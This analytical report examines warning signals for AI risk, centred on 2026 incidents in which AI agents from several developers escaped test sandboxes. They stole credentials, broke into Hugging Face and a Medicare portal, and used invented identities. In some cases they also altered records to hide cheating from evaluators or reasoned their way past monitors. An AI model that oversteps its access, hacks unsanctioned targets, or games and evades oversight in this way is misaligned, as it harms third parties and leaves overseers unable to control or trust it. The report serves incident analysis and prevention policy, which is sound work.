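Testing AI models is becoming harder as more depends on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. General benchmarks may also miss the ability that matters most here, which is acting without people noticing. Anthropic's argument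 begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities of this kind. The company says this claim could fail if the models are better at acting covertly than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as it makes them larger.

A rising capability trend is therefore a more serious warning for a company whose safety depends on limited capability than for one with strong safeguards, because the same trend would leave the first company with less protection.

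### Indicators of disempowerment

Tests of AI models cannot show whether people are gradually losing influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the useful indicators would track how much economies and governments still need people. Their account suggests several:

| What might change | Possible indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need less human work | Workers' share of total income | Other economic changes also affect it |
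| Governments need fewer taxpayers | Share of revenue from taxes on wages | A new tax law can change it overnight |
| Organisations cannot take work back from AI | Time needed to restore service without it | Staff may prepare for the drill |
| AI creates more of the culture | Share of widely read or watched material that AI produces | AI-made material is hard to identify |
| States need fewer police and soldiers | Share of security work that machines could do alone | Governments may keep it secret |

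Wages would be a poor indicator of how much the economy depends on workers. Suppose output doubles while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Their total income rises by half, from 60% to 90% of the original output, even though the economy depends on them less.

All these indicators measure exposure, and none could show that a catastrophe was already happening. If gradual disempowerment has no trigger, people who waited for one before acting would wait indefinitely. They would instead have to choose a level of exposure at which to act, which would involve the same difficulties as setting a capability threshold.

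Researchers could get some help in choosing that level by comparing how well governments in oil states and elsewhere respond to their citizens. The comparison is imperfect because oil states still need soldiers and officials, but it could show whether citizens usually lose political influence after the share of revenue from wages falls, or whether strong institutions prevent that loss.

High AI use also does not show that the change is permanent. An office might give most of its drafting to AI and still be able to take it back within a week. Measuring how readily people can take work back is therefore more informative than measuring how much they use AI.

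### What people actually collect

The best-developed measurements are of the models themselves. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave METR (2026) the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

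METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing misalignment risk than checks tied to one model's public release. By the time of a release check, the company's employees may have used the model for months. METR had already tried company-wide assessments with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a single month, from 16 February to 16 March.

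| Signal | Who collects it | How often in 2026 | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of new models | Developers; METR for some models | Around major releases | Scores and summaries |
| AI's effect on research speed | METR at Anthropic | One in-depth assessment | Conclusions, but little of the key evidence |
| Risk from agents inside companies | METR with four developers | One pilot | Report |
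| Overall risk from its models | Anthropic | February and August | Redacted report |
| Agents' behaviour inside the company | Anthropic, using automated monitoring | Continuing | Limited |
| Past breaches in transcripts | Anthropic | Special searches in summer | Summary of the results |
| Workers' share of income; sources of tax revenue | National statistical offices | Usually quarterly or yearly | Open |
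| International crises | Governments, news media and researchers | Daily | Mostly open |
| Excess permissions; use in critical infrastructure | Individual operators, if anyone | No standard schedule | No common count |
| Recovery time without AI | Proposed drills | No standard schedule | None |
| Safety culture | Companies and staff, informally | Irregular | Mostly disclosures of lapses |

California's SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which is a step towards a common record. Each report will describe an event, so to calculate a rate, regulators would need to know how many agents were running and what access they had.

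Secrecy limits some of the most useful measurements. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence about research speed because the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable. A regulator could see the full evidence in private and publish only the trend and its uncertainty, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's judgement.

The largest gap is in signals that combine how AI agents behave with which critical systems they can access. Developers can monitor their own agents, and power companies or hospitals can see which tasks they have handed over, but neither group can see the whole risk alone. A yearly count of agents with access to critical systems, broken down by model and permission, would let a government work out within hours how many of those systems a newly discovered fault could affect.

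## The 2026 AI agent incidents, read for conditions and triggers

Between January and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but the organisations published detailed accounts, some of which include the agents' written reasoning. Readers can use these accounts to check whether conditions and triggers can be told apart when AI systems do harm.

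### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of the computers that run its service. It did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

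OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access. The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, while The Decoder gives two and a half days for the same number. The two sources may start from different dates, since agents were attacking other outside systems from 9 July but entered Hugging Face's servers only on 11 July.

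The agents ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on their own computers.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the trouble had started much earlier:

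| Date | What happened | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents that lack files for their tasks start leaving each other notes in a shared software store | Condition develops |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; an OpenAI team notices some disallowed access | Accelerator |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the store; a security alert follows, but on-call staff let the test continue | Accelerator |
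| 5–7 July | After the store fails, staff discover the break-in, make repairs and resume hacking tests | Possible trigger |
| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access, set up a new message board and find login credentials for Hugging Face | Possible trigger |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Escalation |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the test, and OpenAI discloses the incident | Response |

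OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Training had strengthened the habit. Some agents earned rewards for cheating or for using parts of their environment that OpenAI had not meant them to use, and such probing increased during one of the research model's training runs. In the same run, serious cases of unauthorised messages between agents, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised messages hardly changed, so monitoring only the total would have missed this increase.

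The trigger is harder to identify. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them on. In Valentino's terms this was an opportunity shock. But agents doing unrelated work had already found six such credentials in May, so without the July discovery the attack would probably have happened a little later. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July passes Straus's counterfactual test more easily, because the attack arose from tests launched after that decision. A later restart under the same conditions could also have led to an attack, though.

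*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's outside review (2026) of the incident, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 joined the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI first said they were after the solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

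METR's review also has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, left out the earlier incidents during training, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Anthropic's open door

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, which involved six runs:

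- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

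The standing condition was an open internet connection. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could search. In at least two of the three incidents, the proximate event was Claude's trouble reaching the target it was supposed to attack.

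In September, Anthropic published close to a direct test of what made the difference. Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and observed what they did next. A developer can rerun an AI agent's decision many times, whereas atrocity researchers can only imagine what would have happened in Rwanda without the plane crash.

Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most of the reruns. Its restraint may have been luck, so a single run can be misleading even when it ends well.

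### The British test and the Medicare portal

AISI's incident was smaller but involved more elaborate deception. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran two hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public project using invented identities. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

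All the models worked under similar conditions, but Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The tendencies of the model therefore seem to have mattered as well as the set-up. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. So the nine runs are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine separate incidents would be.

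AISI had left the internet open and the filters off to test the models at their most capable. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going out of bounds. This cannot be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

The Medicare incident began with a research task, not a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from papers tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from a government health institute. When that failed, it broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records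 or personal information.

OpenAI reviewed billions of training and test runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

| Incident | Standing conditions | Proximate event |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Reduced safeguards, impossible tasks, persistent models, a shared software store | Tests resume; agents regain internet access and find credentials |
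| Anthropic's tests | Reduced safeguards, open internet, no limits on targets | Claude cannot reach its target, or finds an opening outside the exercise |
| AISI's test | Filters off, open internet, no purpose-built monitoring | An agent looks for a way around a hard or faulty exercise |
| Medicare portal | Reduced safeguards, a route to outside systems, a weakness in the portal | The agent fails to get data from its first source |

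### The shared conditions

On 6 August, before the Medicare breach was public, the Institute for Security and Technology identified three conditions common to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. The Medicare breach seems to fit too. The agent lacked the usual safeguards and could reach outside systems, and OpenAI found the breach only in a later review.

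AISI deliberately opened a path to the internet, Anthropic left one open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents made their own. All three cases fit Stix and colleagues' state of vulnerability, but some are easier to spot than others. Checking the permissions people had granted would have revealed the danger at AISI, but at OpenAI it would have shown only that agents could install software packages.

The monitoring condition also needs qualifying, because OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts on 27 June and 5 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant, and OpenAI lacked a clear rule at that point about which behaviour should stop a test.

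These conditions are also too common to predict an incident by themselves. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search were part of an incident. AISI says its choices about internet access and filters were common practice among testers. Like Harff's risk factors, the three conditions identify situations where something could go wrong, but not the ones where it will.

A blocked task is closer to a trigger. It appears in the Medicare breach, in at least two of Anthropic's incidents, in some of AISI's runs and, most prominently, in the OpenAI test. It could also be a useful warning, because a developer can often tell that an agent has been failing for hours before it does any harm. But agents often get stuck, and most then give up, ask for help or keep trying within the rules. The warning would be useful only for agents that also had weak safeguards and other systems within reach.

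### An old weakness and a more persistent model

If the weaknesses were old, a gradual change in the models could explain why the incidents came in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests this about the Hugging Face incident, writing that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. But that remark comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which makes it about a different case. OpenAI had told a model to post the results of a programming challenge only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent about an hour getting around its restrictions to post them on a public website too. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and abandoned that part of the task.

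The evidence that an old weakness became dangerous is therefore direct in the smaller case and only suggestive for Hugging Face. AISI offers better evidence, because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The access stayed the same while the agents using it became more capable, so a structural condition can worsen without anyone changing the set-up.

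Rising capability was only part of the change. OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and its earliest known incident involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of its older models. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer models can evidently be less inclined to overstep, although a 30% rate would still be alarming if it carried over to the real world.

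### The Level 2 rating

The Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents Level 2, or medium, on its scale from 0 to 5, because the behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems and the incidents all showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It considered AISI's case the most worrying because the agent combined technical skill with attempts to manipulate people.

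The framework's own criteria arguably support a higher level. One sign of Level 3 is two or more indicators appearing together, and the institute itself found three in AISI's case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. OpenAI's later finding that serious misbehaviour grew during training would also count towards Level 3.

Level 3 can also require consistent patterns across deployments, but these agents were running in tests or internal work, without the safeguards in customers' versions. The institute counted the incidents as real use because the agents had reached real systems. That is reasonable for judging the harm, but the incidents provide little evidence of how often agents would behave this way for ordinary customers.

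### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Some observers find the incidents less alarming. They argue that some hacking resulted because testers removed the safeguards, asked AI systems to hack, and accidentally or deliberately connected them to the internet. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters turned off. In its July report, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

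This reading is right about how the incidents became possible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The damage was also limited, but "no harm" understates it, because agents stole credentials and read private data.

It explains the agents' behaviour less well. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, which were recklessness and biased reasoning, where a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have inferred so confidently what Claude believed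 from what Claude wrote.

The same bias could weaken a safeguard. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real. But the company's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

The Medicare case is the hardest to dismiss as a hacking exercise that got out of hand, because the task was ordinary research. But none of the published accounts shows an agent pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of unsanctioned action "genie behavior", a term that fits agents that pursued their assigned tasks by means nobody wanted. In these cases, the main danger came from ordinary goals combined with too much access. The incidents are not evidence that a patient,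 scheming system exists, but they could not rule one out either.

### Incidents found by looking for trouble

The cluster of incidents in the summer probably arose partly because companies were looking for them. Anthropic began looking because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Companies that searched less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report, and nobody knows how many they missed. The Institute for Security and Technology leaves open whether AI systems suddenly crossed a threshold, noting that all the cases involve two companies.

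None of the cases tested whether people could stop a catastrophe, either. All were deviations, the mildest category on Apollo Research's scale. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers, but the attack was also shrinking because many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. It is therefore unclear how well the defences would have held against a longer attack.

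A better study of the triggers would include agents that stayed within the rules, as Harff included crises without a genocide. METR analysed only agents that had used the message board, but OpenAI has records of tens of thousands of others from the same set of tests. Comparing agents with the same model, task and time limit could show whether those that joined the attack differed from the others only in having come across the message board, or in some other way.

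## How much time each kind of signal leaves for action

OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about its agents on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert came early enough to prevent the attack, but the staff on call let the test continue. A signal helps only if people can respond before the harm becomes impossible to undo. Their response time has to be shorter than the lead time, which runs from the first usable signal to the point of no return:

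detection + reporting + decision + execution < lead time.

Somebody has to notice the signal, tell the people who can act, choose what to do and then do it. The response time is the sum of these four stages, so shortening the longest one usually helps most. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led staff to stop the test came eleven and a half days later. Staff began stopping the agents about five and a half hours after the alert, when the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for six days. Detection took 98% of the total time, so an instant decision would barely have sped up the response.

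AI agents can still do a lot in five and a half hours. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its tests used that time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. They also took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

Lead times vary, and nobody knows in advance how long a particular one will be. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to come at any moment and comes after five days on average. The chance of responding in time is then exp(−*R*/5), where *R* is the response time in days. That chance is 99% for a response that takes an hour, 82% for one that takes a day, 55% for three days, and 5% for 15 days.

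### Structural and operational prevention

People who try to prevent mass atrocities have long worked on two timescales. In 1997 the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict distinguished structural prevention, which reduces the underlying risks of violence, from operational (or direct) prevention, which tries to stop violence that is about to begin. In *Reducing Risk, Strengthening Resilience*, Bellamy (2016) compares structural prevention to building a house with materials that do not burn easily, and operational prevention to installing sprinklers. A highly flammable house with an open fireplace will probably burn down eventually, even if it has sprinklers.

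Operational prevention made steadier progress in the decade before Bellamy wrote. The UN set up a joint office for early warning, gave priority to protecting civilians in its field operations, and adopted a plan to help the whole organisation respond to human rights emergencies. But operational prevention often starts after the trigger, so people can die even when it succeeds. About 1,500 civilians died in atrocities before Kenya's post-election crisis of 2007–08 was over, though many observers praise the international response as a model.

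Structural prevention lagged behind, and Bellamy gives several reasons. It happens far from the emergencies that attract attention. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary work on courts, government and human rights. National governments and local people do most of it, for reasons of their own. When prevention succeeds, no atrocity occurs, so it is hard to prove that a particular measure was responsible.

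McLoughlin, in *Rethinking the Structural Prevention of Mass Atrocities*, thinks the idea of structural prevention itself needs changing. The Carnegie Commission modelled it on public health, with outsiders diagnosing and removing the "root causes" of violence. McLoughlin objects that this treats violence as inevitable unless somebody intervenes, and overlooks what people in the country already do to manage their differences. He notes that some researchers in medicine also blame this approach for overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment. He would rather combine reducing risks with supporting local sources of resilience.

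In AI, operational prevention includes stopping a group of agents or revoking their credentials. Structural prevention includes giving agents less access in the first place and training hospital staff to work without them. McLoughlin's criticism is useful here because a country can make its power grid safer without removing AI from it. The country could instead make sure that engineers can still run the grid by hand, and it would lose less that way if the feared malfunction never came.

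### What the reporting deadlines cover

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules of New York's RAISE Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
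|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four and a half days, by the longer of two published counts. If a developer discovered such an attack as it began, New York's reporting deadline would pass while the attack was still going on, but California's ordinary deadline would not pass until ten days after it ended.

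The starting date can matter more than the length of the deadline. The next table applies each deadline to four possible starting dates for OpenAI, leaving aside whether the laws covered the incident. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

| Possible start | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: first security alert | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
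| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken over the software store | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: alert that leads staff to stop the test | 20 July | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period had started with the first alert, a 72-hour report would have been due 11 days before the break-in. If it had started only when OpenAI understood what had happened, even a 24-hour report would have come a week too late to help Hugging Face. New York's "reasonable belief" wording could therefore matter, because a company could not delay its report simply by putting off a conclusion. However, the statute joins its two starting points with "or" and does not add "whichever is earlier", so it is open to dispute which one applies.

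The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require harm that has already happened, such as an injury or deaths on a large scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The 24 hours would therefore often start after someone had been hurt, and might not start at all if an AI system were quietly copying itself around the world.

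Neither law would likely have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, whereas this one measured hacking skill. They still think reporting was arguably not mandatory, mainly because an incident that did so little damage may not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

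OpenAI's later investigation strengthened one part of the case for reporting by finding that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. That looks like deception, but it doesn't show whether the risk of catastrophe was materially higher.

A wider definition would catch more incidents early. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers give the government a formal argument for the safety of their systems and report, within 24 hours, any event that weakens it. A government agency could then coordinate emergency containment. The June alert might have qualified, because the agents were misusing the system meant to keep them off the internet. This definition would also produce many reports of events that never led to harm, so the agency would need enough staff to sort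 them.

Under both state laws, the office that receives a report must review it and may pass it on, but the reporting rules do not require it to intervene. The reporting deadlines are therefore better suited to helping governments learn from an incident than to stopping one. Arnold and Llerena accept that many such incidents could have slower deadlines. Where a full report would interfere with containment, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. This makes sense because the people who understand the incident best are usually the ones trying to stop it.

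### Deciding before the event

If an incident can run its course in days, people have to make most of the decisions before it starts. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

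Others have made similar arguments about governments. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the US government prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics, where officials plan for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that improvising a response entirely from scratch in an AI crisis would probably take too long. It wants international institutions to keep ready-made tools for particular situations, so that states could act without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that a 2025 update to China's AI safety framework made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. This is a start, but officials cannot work out from a general principle which specific actions to take in an emergency, such as which computers to switch off.

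People can settle such questions early with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a particular action if they observe a particular event. For example, a developer might decide that if an agent reaches an outside network during a sealed test, the engineer on call will stop every run of that model within ten minutes, without asking anyone's permission. This commitment specifies the observation, the action, the time limit and the person responsible. A promise to "respond appropriately to serious incidents" would leave staff to decide all of these during the emergency.

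OpenAI is now building rules of this form. It plans to assign severity levels to behaviours such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, with a response for each level. It will also specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. For training runs, it plans thresholds to separate problems that need immediate containment from those that can wait until the next run. These rules directly address the failure of 27 June. But the four changes OpenAI lists for its incident response do not include regular exercises, which would show whether a tired engineer at a weekend would use the power to stop a test.

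Hugging Face also learned that some preparations only help if they start before an attack. Commercial AI models refused to help its staff analyse the intrusion, so it advises other companies to choose and check in advance a model they can run on their own computers. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

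How much evidence a rule should require depends on what the action costs. Acting is worthwhile, on a simple reckoning, if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *e* is the share of the harm that acting would prevent, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose that pausing a test costs $100,000 and would prevent all of a $10 million breach. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 1%, even though up to 99 alarms in 100 would be false. Cutting off AI systems that hospitals depend on could itself kill people, so a rule for that should require much stronger evidence. Cheap, reversible actions can be automatic, in the same way that stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices.

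RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior US officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. These exercises are useful for crises that last days or weeks. An incident that lasts hours could do its harm before officials meet, so the people closest to the computers need authority to act first.

The weakness of if-then commitments is that companies make them when they are easy to keep and must honour them when doing so is hard. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. If a company can rewrite a commitment as it nears the line, the commitment is closer to a forecast of the company's behaviour than to a promise. Laws or contracts could make commitments harder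 to change, but they would also make a badly chosen line harder to correct.

### Slow signals and the missing deadline

Drift signals usually leave people enough time to act but no particular moment at which they must. Waiting one more month never looks very dangerous. In the first year of the earlier five-year example, a month added only about 0.03% to the risk of catastrophe, yet stopping the rise in the fourth year instead of the second roughly tripled the total risk.

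Acting on a warning of slow change is also harder to justify than pausing a test. Limits on agents' access or the pace of AI research could last for years and affect many useful systems. Even the best atrocity forecasts produce many false alarms, and a false alarm about slow change would be hard to recognise. If a government restricted AI in hospitals and no disaster followed, supporters would say the policy had worked, while opponents would say it had never been needed.

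This weakens political pressure for a restriction, because the companies that would lose money from it know who they are and can object now, while the people it would save cannot know that they would otherwise have been harmed.

The state laws contain the beginnings of a system for slow signals. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. Quarterly summaries can still fall behind fast-changing systems, but officials would see the trend. Arnold and Llerena worry that some state laws restrict sharing of these assessments. Information about a national danger could then stay in a state agency that has little power to respond.

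A schedule also creates set times for decisions, which slow change does not. An agent's access to a power grid could, for instance, expire every six months unless the operator showed that staff could still run the grid without it. Because somebody would have to justify each renewal, neglect would end the access and make the system safer, instead of leaving it more exposed as it does when access is open-ended. The method works only if renewal does not become a formality, and it would take a lot of work to apply to thousands of small, harmless uses.

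### Will a warning shot supply the pressure?

Some people hope that a warning shot will prompt action where slow signals cannot. In AI policy, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they can no longer respond. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the Hugging Face intrusion would finally lead to safety regulation. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, also called it a "clear warning shot" and listed questions that Congress should ask.

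The hope is reasonable, because disasters can change policy when years of argument have not. In response to the intrusion, OpenAI stopped the model that had led the attack and began to rewrite its procedures, and Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. But these were company decisions, mostly about the security of tests and the behaviour of models, and they did little about the rest of society's dependence on AI.

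A warning shot might not lead to effective policy. First, people have to know that AI was involved. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen, investigators might never find out, and scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid. The incident also has to make people want more caution. A successful cyberattack can just as easily lead to demands for more powerful AI to defend against the next one. Covino and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards, but also want to give US agencies and critical infrastructure operators access to the most capable hacking models. Both recommendations may be sensible, though the second would spread powerful AI further.

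People can also get used to incidents that gradually get worse. An attack that would have shocked people in 2024 may seem ordinary after dozens of smaller ones. Even a severe event may not lead to a lasting response. Covid killed millions of people, but many governments have since done less to prepare for the next pandemic than public health experts recommended.

A rough calculation shows how failed or slow responses reduce the chance that a warning shot leads to useful action in time. Suppose warning shots occur at random at an average rate of 0.5 a year and catastrophes at 0.1 a year. The chance that a warning shot comes first is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If only three in ten warning shots lead to effective policy, the useful ones arrive at 0.15 a year, and the chance that one of them comes before a catastrophe is 60%. If the policy then takes two years to work, the chance that it does so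 before a catastrophe falls to 49%.

Preparation could improve these odds considerably. If having a good law already drafted meant that seven in ten warning shots led to effective policy, and the law took half a year to work, the chance would be about 74%. All these rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that catastrophes arrive at random. A scheming AI system would have a reason to avoid giving any warning, so a government that waited for one would be least protected against scheming, which is the threat that worries Christiano most.

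### A replacement prepared in advance

Slow preparation can make a sudden event manageable. Suppose an AI company, while testing an unreleased model, found a mathematical weakness in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The discovery would be a trigger, because anyone who learned the method could start using it. But if the weakness did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, a replacement would already be available.

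The response would go through the usual four stages. The company would detect the weakness itself, report it to the government and decide with officials how much to tell the public. Execution, the fourth stage, would probably be the slowest, because every organisation that used the old encryption would have to replace it.

Replacing vulnerable cryptography would take far longer without the new post-quantum standards. The US standards agency NIST began choosing them in 2016 and published the first in 2024. If that work started only after the discovery and went at the same pace, the first replacements would be ready eight years later. Because the standards already exist, governments and companies could speed up a migration that was already under way.

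The people who prepared the standards were worried about quantum computers, not mathematical discoveries by AI models. Structural prevention has a considerable advantage over an emergency plan, which usually has to anticipate the trigger, at least roughly. Replacing weak cryptography helps against any attack that works on the old kind but not the new. Similarly, hospital staff who can work without AI can keep working whether the AI fails because of a software fault, a war or its own hidden goals.

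The company could also lengthen the lead time by keeping its method secret, which would make it harder for others to exploit the weakness before the migration was complete. But if one company's model could make such a discovery, a rival's might soon do the same, so secrecy would probably add only limited time.

Even with a replacement ready, the response could fall short. A technology company can change its systems much faster than all the banks, hospitals and makers of household devices can change theirs. Switching also could not protect weakly encrypted messages that someone had already copied and stored. A criminal group or hostile state that made the same discovery would not tell the government.

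The example also depends on a replacement that experts could design in advance. Nothing comparable exists for a superintelligent system that has escaped human control, or for institutions that have stopped responding to people. For those dangers, structural prevention would have to reduce exposure to them.

### Matching the action to the lead time

The lead times below are rough judgements. The 2026 incidents tested only the first row.

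| Signal | Typical lead time | Suitable action | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: AI agents break out of a test | Hours to days | Stop the agents, cut their network access and revoke credentials under rules agreed beforehand | Nobody notices, or nobody feels able to stop the test |
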